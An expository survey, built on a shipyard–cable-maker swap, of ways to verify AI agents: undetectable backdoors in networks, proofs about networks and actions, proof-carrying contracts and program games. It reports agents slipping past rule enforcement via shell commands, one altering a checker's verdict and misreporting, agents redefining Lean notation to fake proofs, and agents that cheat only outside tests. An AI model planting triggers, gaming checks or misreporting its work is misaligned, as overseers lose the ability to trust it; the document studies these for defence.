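Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so no feasible amount of testing will expose the change. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on them. Someone who reads the altered classifier might still notice the signature check, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

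The second construction hides the trigger even from an inspector who has the complete network and its training data. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and takes its cosine. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, so training sets only the second layer's. The attacker runs the usual algorithm on the usual data but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the final decision.

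The theorem states that no efficient algorithm can tell such a network from one trained honestly, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

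An honest owner of one of these networks cannot rely on sending a proof that it has no trigger, because an efficient way of finding such proofs would contradict the theorem. The inspector may see the weights, the data and even the random numbers, so the inspector could run the owner's proof search. No sound proof exists for a network that has a trigger, so if the search usually succeeded on honest networks, it would be an efficient test for triggers.

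The second theorem covers only yes-or-no classifiers with a random first layer, whereas the makers of language models train every layer. The paper leaves open whether the hidden pattern can survive such training. In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable triggers to deeper networks and language models, provided their owners have scrambled them with a cryptographic method, ostensibly to protect trade secrets. A relying party can refuse a scrambled network. Both results show that a clean inspection is weak evidence if the counterpart had a reason to plant a trigger, but neither suggests that most networks contain one.

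### Removing a trigger without finding it

The shipyard might try to destroy a trigger it can't see by training the network a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can fail completely, because anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that computes the same outputs and doesn't change at all under the standard training method. The shipyard could also run the network on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This removes any trigger that changes the input much less than the noise does. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise ruins the network's ordinary answers.

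The two companies could also prevent the second attack by choosing the random numbers together. Each commits to a secret list, then both reveal their lists and add them together, so neither controls the result. The cable maker would then have to prove that it trained the network with those numbers. The proof takes far more computation than the training itself, and this method doesn't help if the shipyard also depends on the cable maker to decide how to train the network.

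*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) shows that one can sometimes remove every trigger without detecting any. The basic trick is easiest to see with strings of bits. Suppose that the correct answer for a string x is whether a certain set of its positions contains an odd number of 1s, and that the network is right on 99 per cent of all strings.

1. Draw a random string r, and make a second string by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a 1.
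2. Ask the network about r and about the second string.
3. Answer "odd" for x if exactly one of the two replies is "odd", and "even" otherwise.

The answer for x is right if both replies are right. Each string on its own is completely random, so each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the answer is right at least 98 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new random strings and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. The network never receives x, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect.

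The paper extends the method to linear and polynomial functions, and to correct answers that are close to a combination of a few such patterns. The condition applies to the correct answers, not to the network, so an attacker can't get around it by building the network differently. But the method needs the correct answers to have this kind of structure, and nobody knows of one for the question of whether a trading partner's message is a genuine promise to ship.

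### Short proofs from an understanding of the network

A verifier like α,β-CROWN doesn't explain why a network behaves as it does. Interpretability researchers look for such explanations, which could make proofs shorter. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small, single-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works.

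The researchers had worked out that the network gives more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number with the most weight. A proof can therefore check how the network treats pairs of numbers instead of whole lists. The team wrote and compared 102 such proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but the loss was smaller when they were based on a more faithful explanation of the network.

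Most of the loss came from what the explanation left out. Besides the main mechanism that the explanation describes, a trained network contains many small terms that look like noise. A proof has to account for these terms, either by checking them one by one, which makes the proof long again, or by assuming that they all push in the wrong direction.

A later project by Wilson Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. These proofs are about trained networks, but the networks are so small that the researchers could always check their results by trying every input. Nobody has a comparably complete explanation of a large language model.

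### Heuristic arguments

If 1,000 noise terms each shift an output by up to 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 10. If the terms are unrelated and as likely to push up as down, the total is typically about √1,000 × 0.01, or 0.3. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Eric Neyman, Mark Xu and FairBot co-author Paul Christiano, proposes making this second kind of reasoning precise. It describes heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. These arguments produce estimates, which further arguments can change.

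For example, suppose that in the network with two hidden units, c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and s anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent keeps its steel if h₂ is at least as large as h₁. Treating h₁ and h₂ as independent gives a 1.25 per cent chance that this happens, but the interval proof showed that the true chance is 0. The estimate improves once someone points out that both units depend on the price of steel, so a high price lowers both.

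In this case the first estimate was too pessimistic, but it could as easily have been too optimistic. That is a serious weakness between parties who don't trust each other, because a hidden trigger is a connection between quantities that look unrelated, and the cable maker would have no reason to point it out. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues developed the idea, hopes that a good enough heuristic explanation of a network's normal behaviour could be used to detect when the network produces an output for some other reason.

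The methods are at an early stage. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models produce outputs too rare to appear in random tests. Searching for inputs likely to cause the output worked better than extrapolating from the network's internal numbers, and both worked better than plain random testing. For now, the shipyard would learn more from searching for bad behaviour than from a heuristic argument.

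### A legible representative

All these methods are meant to make the network itself trustworthy. The cable maker could instead keep its network private and send a small ordinary program to make the deal. This idea comes up in forum discussions about superintelligent systems that can't understand each other. Each system submits a negotiator that is easy to reason about, and the negotiators meet in a program game. Each side has a reason to send a simple program, because the other side will cooperate only with one it can understand. People could also submit negotiators.

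In the small example, such a program can replace the network exactly. Working through the cases shows that the network ships if and only if s is less than 2c. This rule makes the flaw obvious, because the agent ships on very little evidence when steel is cheap. The representative doesn't have to copy the flaw. The cable maker could send "ship if and only if the shipyard has sent a signed release order", and FairBot could find a proof about that program.

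The cable maker could still ignore the deal its representative makes. To prevent this, the representative must hold the only signing key that the warehouse accepts, just as an attested agent must. The cable maker's private intentions then don't matter for this deal.

Tegmark proposes a similar approach for AI in general, in which people use powerful networks to discover algorithms and write them as ordinary programs with proofs, then run only the programs. He compares this to asking an AI researcher who has found a better way to steer a rocket to write the method down instead of steering the rocket. He conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to express a larger share of what they have learned in this form. Nobody has shown this, and the share may stay small for skills such as judging whether a photograph shows the right grade of steel, but a release rule for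 a swap doesn't require such skills.

### What AI systems can now verify

Tegmark also reported how well language models did this kind of work by late 2025. When people wrote the program and the specification and the model wrote only the proof, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. When people wrote only the specification, models produced a verified program in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

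More recent projects are much larger than a single benchmark task. Two developers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions without a wrong answer, but it comes with no proof of its own correctness, so the evidence that it is correct comes only from testing.

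In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build software that comes with proofs. Many verification tools translate a question about a program into a logical formula and pass it to a solver. Anyone can check a violation that the solver finds, but when it reports that none exists, there is nothing to check, and such reports are sometimes wrong. Philipp's agents modified two solvers to output a certificate, which records the reasoning behind the answer. The agents also wrote small certificate checkers, each with a proof that it accepts only valid certificates.

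Agents based mainly on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 132,000 lines of code and proofs. A human decided what to build and reviewed about 5,100 lines of specifications. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 programs, including the answers used to verify the checkers themselves. All 20 programs came from Philipp or the agents, so this result doesn't show how well the system would work on other people's software. The checkers also exposed errors in well-known tools. One solver ignored part of its input and produced a valid proof about a different problem, which is why the recipient of a proof has to work out for itself what the proof should establish.

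Philipp then tested the system with planted faults. The checkers rejected every false proof, but the ordinary software that kept the agents to the rules had six gaps, and 14 planted faults got through before Philipp's agents closed those gaps. For instance, the rule against changing an approved specification blocked the agents' editing tools but not simple shell commands. One agent that Philipp had told to deceive the system altered the code that prints the checker's verdict, then said in its final report that it had created nothing. Separate reviewers also found errors in the agents' honest work that the agents' own tests had missed. Nearly all of those reviewers were copies of the same model, so they may share blind spots.

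The specifications remain the weak point, because a program can be correctly proven to meet its specification and still contain a hidden trigger. One specification required that a checker accept only valid proofs. A checker that rejects certain valid proofs when it meets a secret trigger still satisfies this, and so does one that quietly sends a copy of its input elsewhere. Philipp didn't build such checkers, but pointed out that no tool in the system would have stopped them.

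This is easier to deal with than a trigger in a network's weights, because a person can read the specification. In the swap, the shipyard writes the specification. If it requires only that the cable maker's program send a release order whenever the shipyard's agent does, a program that cancels the order a minute later still passes. The shipyard has to anticipate this and add a line that forbids it.

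## Proofs about actions instead of agents

The shipyard could also check only what the cable maker's agent does, without reading its network. The agent can then be any program, but each of its actions needs a proof before it takes effect. The proofs are about payments, messages and release orders, so nobody has to prove anything about a trillion weights.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) develop this idea in detail in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. They borrow the division of labour from proof-carrying code, but each proof covers a single tool call, such as a request to book a room or send a document. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the Airlock's tools. It sends a proof with each request. If the proof is valid, the Airlock makes the call. Otherwise, it doesn't, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

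### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent. The contract has three clauses, which must hold at every moment:

- Committed spending on the trip, including fees, is at most €2,000.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

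No formula defines a good hotel, so the two sides choose a language model and a prompt in advance and accept the resulting ratings as final. The family also deposits €300 with the Airlock as payment for the agency. The agency gets this money once its agent proves that all three nights have confirmed bookings and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the family.

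The Airlock keeps records of spending, ratings, bookings and disclosures. A state is the contents of these records at a given moment. Each tool comes with a model that specifies which states may occur while the tool runs. The model may include states that never occur, but it must include all that do.

When the agent requests a call, the Airlock writes down the statement that the agent has to prove. For every state that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see:

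1. the model allows at least one state during the call, and
2. every state that the model allows during the call satisfies the clauses.

Without the first condition, a call for which the model allowed no states would pass automatically, however harmful it was. A similar quirk of logic makes DIMCID defect against everyone.

Suppose the agent has spent nothing so far and Hotel Aurora has a rating of 8. The agent asks to book a night there for up to €900. In a simple model of the booking tool, the records during the call are either unchanged or contain the new booking and show €900 of spending. Both states satisfy all three clauses, so the agent can prove the statement and the Airlock books the room.

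Before that, the agent had tried to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The room cost only €260, but the hotel had no rating. The model allows a state in which an unrated hotel is booked, which breaks the third clause. The statement is therefore false, so a sound checker won't accept any proof of it. The agent then asked for a rating, and the hotel got a 5. Asking again didn't help, because the Airlock had stored the first answer and returned it.

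The Airlock needs no information about the commission and doesn't have to detect fraudulent emails. If the agent believes a fake email from the visa office and tries to send the passport to a new address, the call fails because the address isn't the consulate's.

The agent has to allow for whatever it can't see. Suppose the Airlock showed it only that spending was between €0 and €1,200. A €900 booking would then fail even if the agent had spent nothing, because the total might reach €2,100, but an €800 booking would pass.

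The payment to the agency works in the same way. The model of the settlement tool allows no states unless the job is complete, so the agent has to prove that the job is complete to meet the first condition. Once it has, the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family, so the family can't receive the trip and then refuse to pay.

### Keeping the clauses true between calls

Prices change and deadlines approach while the agent is looking for a proof. The Airlock therefore runs a control routine between calls. This routine can wait, correct a problem or close the contract. Each request includes the number of runs of the routine that its proof allows for. The proof has to cover every state that those runs could lead to, and the request expires if the Airlock can't carry it out in time.

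The control routine has to act before a clause fails. In one of the paper's examples, a company lets an agent run cloud computing jobs on a budget. Suppose the budget is €100, the jobs cost up to €6 an hour, and stopping them takes up to ten minutes. The bill can then grow by €1 during the shutdown. A clause that allowed a bill of €100 would be useless, because by then it would be too late to stop. The clause is instead

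bill + hourly rate × remaining shutdown time ≤ budget

so the bill may reach €99 while the jobs are running. If the routine checks every ten minutes, it can wait for another check only if the bill is at most €98. Otherwise it stops the jobs. During the shutdown the bill rises by at most as much as the reserved amount falls, so the clause stays true.

### Permitted actions and smart contracts

A more common way to restrict an agent is to write rules about which actions it may take. A rule for the trip might allow at most €600 a night. This keeps the total within €2,000, but it also rules out one night at €900 and two at €500, for a total of €1,900. The contract allows this combination because the agent only has to prove that each booking keeps the total within the budget.

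Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their condition is the least restrictive safe one for given tool models and given information, so no safe rule can allow a call that it forbids. In the travel example, though, an ordinary rule could do just as well by adding the new amount to the total, comparing the result with €2,000 and looking up the hotel's rating. Their condition is more useful when such a rule is hard to work out. For example, a clause can easily forbid a self-driving car to crash, but listing every situation in which braking would cause a crash is hard. Whoever writes the contract then needs only the clause and the models, and the agent has to find an argument for the situation it is in.

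Smart contracts also enforce agreements automatically, but they are programs on a blockchain and control what happens there. A proof-carrying contract can cover hotel bookings and passports, and could use a blockchain as one way to make payments.

### What the theorems establish

The main theorem is that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. The argument goes through the calls in order:

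1. The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses.
2. If the clauses hold when a call begins, the accepted proof shows that they hold in every state that the model allows during the call.
3. The model includes every state that can really occur during the call, so the clauses hold throughout it.
4. A proof checked once, at the start, shows the same for the control routine.
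5. Each step therefore leaves the clauses true for the next one.

The argument doesn't refer to the agent's intentions or intelligence. A further theorem shows that the contract closes in at most one way, either with payment after the agent has proved that the job is complete or with the agreed termination procedure. If there is a deadline, one of these procedures begins by then.

These results are about the Airlock's records, but the family cares about its bank account. The paper connects the two by having the Airlock record each payment instruction before sending it, with a limit on the amount. If the payment provider respects that limit, then

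total charged ≤ total of the limits issued ≤ total recorded ≤ €2,000

The Airlock needs to record each payment before sending it. If it waited for receipts, the agent could send two instructions for €1,200 each before the first receipt arrived, and the charges could reach €2,400. Recording first also covers charges that arrive after the contract has closed.

The guarantee rests on seven assumptions, each of which could fail in the travel contract.

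| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | It accepts a false statement |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the amount after the check |
| The control routine starts the contract properly and keeps the clauses true | It needs longer to close the contract than the deadline allows |
| The models cover everything the tools do | Booking a room also adds insurance, which the model omits |
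| The records match the world | The hotel cancels a room that the records show as reserved |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has a copy of the card number |
| The clauses say what the parties meant | The flight and the hotel are for different dates |

Isolation is hard to replace with better models. If the agent could spend the family's money directly, a model that left this out would be wrong, while one that included it would allow overspending during every call, so no call would pass. The contract works only if the agent has no other way to pay.

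The assumption about records depends partly on businesses that neither side controls. A digital signature can show that a confirmation came from the booking service, but it can't guarantee that the hotel will keep the room. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest writing down who is responsible for each assumption, what evidence supports it and which risks the parties accept. Much of this work could be reusable. Once experts have checked a payment tool's model and supporting arguments, the tool could be used in many contracts, as long as the other tools don't affect it in ways its model leaves out.

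The theorems don't guarantee that the agent will accomplish anything. An agent that finds no proofs does no harm, but it also fails to complete its task, such as booking a trip. Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long.

### What exists so far

The paper comes with definitions and proofs in Lean, so a computer can check the mathematics. This doesn't establish that a real payment provider behaves as modeled. The session with the two hotels is an illustration with simplified proofs, and the paper leaves practical evaluation to later work. That evaluation should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time and whether they finish useful work at a reasonable cost, and it must not count blocking every action as a success.

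Many of the proofs should be easy. Lean's existing tools can routinely check that 900 is less than 2,000, and an agent can pass harder problems to an AI system that specialises in proofs.

Making sure that the proof applies to the call takes more care. Lean lets users define their own notation, so an agent could redefine the symbols in the required statement so that the statement just meant "true", and then prove that. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that have exploited a Lean submission system in this way. The Airlock avoids this by building the statement itself, in a form that submitted notation can't affect.

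### Certificates and automatic solvers

Gabbay's certificates, also from 2026, are meant to show that an action satisfies an agreed rule without necessarily revealing the data behind it. The method turns a rule into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false. The statement a = b becomes (a − b)², which is 0 only if a and b are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication. Comparisons such as "at most €2,000" become separate checks that give 0 or 1.

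Suppose the rule is that the new total equals the old total plus the price, and that the passport either stays where it is or goes to the consulate. Let s be 1 if the agent sends the passport and 0 if it doesn't, let r be the recipient's number, and let the consulate be number 7. The rule becomes

(new total − old total − price)² + s²(r − 7)² = 0

If the sums are right, the left side is 0 when the passport goes to the consulate and 4 when it goes to recipient 9. A cryptographic proof can show that the left side is 0, and a zero-knowledge proof can do so without revealing the price or the recipient.

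A certificate can also cover the steps of a calculation. In one of Gabbay's examples, the evidence for the claim that 2² = 4 is a table with columns for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, in which each later result points to the one it depends on. A table with only the last column fails the check, even though its result is true, because the earlier steps are missing.

This kind of certificate covers the data the agent supplies with the action. It can show that a €900 booking fits the budget, but by itself it doesn't cover a fee that the hotel adds an hour later. A proof in the Airlock covers that fee if the tool's model allows for it. The two methods could work together, since a formal proof is also a series of steps that refer to earlier ones. In principle, an agent could send a certificate that it has a valid proof and keep the proof private. This would be useful because the Airlock's log shows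 both parties every accepted request and its proof.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic solver to do the reasoning instead. The agent must express each intended action as logical constraints. The solver then looks for a way the action could break any of a fixed set of safety rules, and the system allows the action only if there is none. Jin and colleagues' proof-of-guardrail establishes less about the action, because it shows only that a particular filter ran.

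Wu and colleagues tested a prototype in two scenarios. In the first, language models tried to get around limits on money transfers, for example by splitting a forbidden transfer into several steps. No attack succeeded, the system blocked no legitimate transfers, and the logical check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. In the second, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to get data out of a simulated company, then stopped and reported that it couldn't reach its goal. The researchers designed both scenarios themselves, so the results show that the system can enforce its rules but provide little evidence about whether people can write adequate rules for an unfamiliar business.

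With a solver, the agent doesn't have to find proofs, but the rules have to be simple enough for the solver to decide, and the trusted base now includes the whole solver. Philipp's solver certificates address the second problem. The formal model in Wu and colleagues' paper also allows each action only one result. A hotel that might add a fee doesn't fit this model unless the designer assumes the worst case.

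Wu and colleagues object to proof-carrying code because a model's proof may not match the action the system carries out. The Airlock addresses this by deriving the statement to be proved from the call it will execute. In both designs, someone still has to make sure that the formal description of an action matches what the tool does.

### Trusting the action or the agent

In the copper swap, instead of trusting the cable maker's agent, the shipyard could put its copper under the control of the Airlock, with the agent running inside. The Airlock releases the copper once the agent proves that the steel has arrived, and otherwise returns it to the shipyard at midnight. If everything works, either both loads change hands and each owner nets 2, or neither does and each gets 0. The cable maker can't take the copper without sending steel, so the shipyard no longer has to estimate how its own choice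 affects the cable maker's, or predict what the cable maker will do, as FairBot must.

The cable maker can lose under this contract even if it delivers its steel. If the steel arrives at two minutes to midnight and the cable maker's agent can't find a proof in time, the Airlock returns the copper to the shipyard, as agreed. The shipyard then has both loads and nets 3, while the cable maker loses 1. A better contract would also put the steel under the Airlock's control and return it if the deal fell through.

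A major advantage of proofs about actions is that the agent can change without anyone having to repeat the arguments about the tools. The cable maker could install a new network every day. Nobody has to approve the new network's reasoning as a whole, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, just as it doesn't when Weaver's old checker stays in place.

But the clauses only rule out bad actions, and the family wants a good trip. If Hotel Belvedere had a rating of 7, the agent could book it for the commission even if a better hotel next door cost less. The family could add a clause about comparing prices, but the agent could still serve the agency's interests in anything the clauses didn't cover. A hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating from the model. An agent that shared the family's goals wouldn't need a clause for each of these cases, but nobody can yet prove that an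 agent has such goals.

The contract also covers only what goes through the Airlock. If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sends to the model, including private details of the trip. In the swap, the cable maker's staff could still call the warehouse and cancel the order, as they could after a proof about the agent. Both approaches require somebody to control the goods, but a proof about the agent also requires somebody to understand its program.

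Both sides have to trust the Airlock instead of each other. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host it, because remote attestation shows the parties which software is running. Given the 2025 attacks on attestation hardware, this seems too permissive if the host is one of the parties and has physical access to the machine. A host that both sides trust would be safer, but with such a host, a simple swap would need only escrow. The proofs are more useful when the agent must make many decisions, such as when it plans a trip, and neither side wants to ask a person to approve each one.

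An enforceable contract can also harm people who never agreed to it. Two suppliers could use one to keep their prices high, even though every call would come with a valid proof. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring approval or disclosure for some kinds of contract, but someone outside the contract would have to decide which ones.

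## How much of a program to reveal

An agent in the Airlock can keep its whole program secret, because the Airlock controls the goods. If the two companies deal directly, the shipyard's agent has to learn something about the cable maker's agent, but not everything. For instance, the cable maker would rather hide the lowest price its agent accepts.

### Beliefs instead of code

In the program games discussed so far, each program reads all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program instead receives a belief about the other program, which lists the programs the counterpart might have submitted and gives a probability for each. The counterpart's actual program determines this belief through a fixed rule. If the belief always names the right program with certainty, the game is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the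 counterpart submits, it carries no information, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a short proof that its opponent cooperates, needs a small change to work with beliefs. The new version searches for such a proof about each program on the list, then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds one. It cooperates if the total is at least α, a threshold set higher for more caution. Suppose it assigns 50 per cent to DUPOC, 30 per cent to CooperateBot and 20 per cent to DefectBot. It finds proofs for the first two, which total 80 per cent, so it cooperates by shipping the copper if α is 0.8 or less. If the counterpart turns out to be DefectBot, the shipyard loses its copper, which could never happen with the original DUPOC.

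### Changes that the other side can't see

A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes whatever move the player prefers. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the program game has exactly the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game. (The theorem covers equilibria in which the owners don't choose their programs at random.) In the swap, both agents then keep their goods:

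1. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which both agents ship.
2. The cable maker could replace its program with one that looks the same to the shipyard's agent but keeps the steel.
3. The shipyard's agent would receive the same belief as before, so it would still ship.
4. The cable maker would get 3 instead of 2, so the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium.

The swap fails even if only the cable maker can deviate undetected. The paper shows that, in equilibrium, such a player always makes its best reply to the other's move, which here means keeping the steel. The shipyard is then better off keeping its copper than sending it for nothing. It can't make up for the cable maker's secrecy by publishing more of its own code.

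The amount of code a company publishes is therefore a poor measure of how far others can trust its agent. The cable maker could publish 99 per cent of the code and still cheat undetected if the missing 1 per cent controls whether the cable ships.

Black-box testing has the same weakness. Suppose the shipyard can run as many test deals as it likes with the cable maker's agent but can't look inside it. The cable maker can then change what the agent does on any input outside the tests without changing a test result. As Duclaux and colleagues note, such tests deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish a real deal from a test. A clean record doesn't rule out an agent that cheats only in real deals, as the statistics of testing already showed, and by the theorem, a selfish owner has a reason to submit such an agent.

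### Eight programs under different degrees of transparency

To see what happens between full secrecy and full access, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a set of eight programs, with the same payoffs as in the copper swap. Four of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four run their opponent against simple test programs:

- TitForTatBot copies what the opponent does to CooperateBot.
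- DBot does the opposite of what the opponent does to DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent.

With full transparency, the equilibria form three groups.

| Group | Example of what each owner submits | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each |
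|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DUPOC | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third, EBot a sixth | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each owner submits DUPOC at least one ninth of the time. DUPOC protects the other cooperative programs from defectors. If an owner used only CooperateBot and DUPOC, and submitted CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time, DefectBot would earn more than 2 on average, and the other owner would switch to it.

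The researchers also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and become more common if they earn more than average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, and in 955 of them it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

They then reduced the transparency, which they measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so knowing the answer to one of them gives a transparency of 1/3. In one version, programs that behaved alike were easy to confuse, and in the other, programs with similar code were. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

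| Caution (α) | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α at 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both sides cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. With α at 1, only full transparency was enough, because anything less leaves some probability on DefectBot.

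These results depend on which programs are in the set. Removing CUPOD did not change the share of populations that reached full cooperation, but adding two "troll" programs, each of which defects against only one program, reduced it to 97.5 per cent. The troll aimed at DUPOC cooperates with DefectBot, so DefectBot earns 3 from it and DUPOC earns nothing. With two more proof-based programs in the set, the share returned to 100 per cent.

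The figures above also assume that short consistency proofs don't exist, which is an open question that affects DUPOC's moves against DBot and EBot. If they do exist, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency. Under partial transparency, there is then no single threshold for cooperation, because at high levels of caution it can appear at a low transparency, vanish and return as transparency rises.

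We can't learn much about real agents from the exact thresholds, because a real counterpart might be running any of countless programs, and it isn't clear what a transparency of 0.48 would mean in that case. The general pattern is more believable, although the paper doesn't prove that more transparency always makes more cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues want to know what makes cooperation possible partly so that designers can prevent it, since AI systems that trust each other could also coordinate against the people they serve.

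### Cooperation from a single number

A program can be given as little as one number about the other program. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only a score for how much the two programs differ in how they make the present decision. Suppose each owner picks a threshold, and the owner's agent ships if its score is at or below that threshold. The score is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both owners pick a threshold of 1, neither score exceeds 1, so both agents always ship.

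The cable maker might try to cheat a little by lowering its threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most one half:

1. The thresholds now differ by x, so each agent's score is x plus its error.
2. The cable maker's agent ships if this is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x.
3. The shipyard's agent ships if its own score is at most 1, which has probability 1 − x.
4. The cable maker expects 3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x, which is less than the 2 it had.

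Lowering the threshold further brings in at most 1.5, and raising it also loses money, so it is an equilibrium for both thresholds to be 1. This equilibrium holds because the cable maker can't change its behaviour without changing the score. As usual, mutual defection is also an equilibrium, for example when both thresholds are 0.

The paper proves that, with the right measure of difference between programs, a single number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code. This result is limited because the number used in the proof only shows whether both owners submitted the agreed programs, and whoever calculates it still has to know what they submitted. The paper suggests that a mediator could supply the number, or that agents could notice that they came from the same code base.

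A score based on a more natural measure has an advantage over full transparency, which allows very unequal equilibria. If exact copies always get the lowest difference and a few other conditions hold, the best equilibrium in a game like the swap gives both owners the same payoff, because an owner who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's program.

Neural networks don't easily learn to use such a score. The researchers tested them in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual defection gives each side −5 and mutual cooperation gives each side −1. When the networks took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection. The researchers then tried first training each network to do well against copies of itself and against random programs. With this initial training, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff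 over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training, but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they trained against each other.

Language models respond to similarity scores without any such preparation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of them went from always defecting at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. The researchers took only ten samples for each setting.

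This is weaker grounds for trust than the equilibrium with thresholds, where an owner who makes its agent less cooperative also makes the score worse. Here, the score is fixed before the model chooses, so defecting doesn't lower it, and whether to cooperate is again the disputed question about a player and its double. Some models also accepted meaningless scores. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only two treated it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to these scores, so anyone who can invent a high score could get an agent built on one of them to send the copper.

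### What a readable agent gives away

Disclosure can also harm the agent that discloses. An owner who reads TitForTatBot's rule in advance can send OBot, which passes the test with CooperateBot and then keeps its steel. Similarly, someone who has a neural network's weights can use them to search for inputs that make it misbehave, which is usually much faster than trying inputs on a closed system.

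Code can also reveal the worst deal an agent will accept. Suppose the shipyard wants to buy steel that costs the cable maker €1,000 to supply and is worth €3,000 to the shipyard. Any price in between benefits both. If the shipyard's agent can read in the code that the cable maker's agent will accept anything above €1,000, it offers €1,001 and takes nearly all of the €2,000 gain.

A different program would reverse this. Suppose the cable maker's agent refuses any price below €2,900, and the shipyard's agent can read that rule. Its best reply is to pay €2,900 and keep a gain of €100. Kovařík and colleagues show that when simulation is subsidised, the player who can be simulated gains the advantage of committing first. In some games this benefits only that player. The shipyard might therefore do better if it couldn't read the program, since a demand it can't see has no effect on its decision.

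Both owners may try this. If the shipyard's agent has committed to paying at most €1,100, there is no sale, and the owners together lose the €2,000. They could avoid this by agreeing on a fair price before writing their programs, but then they would have to negotiate that price themselves.

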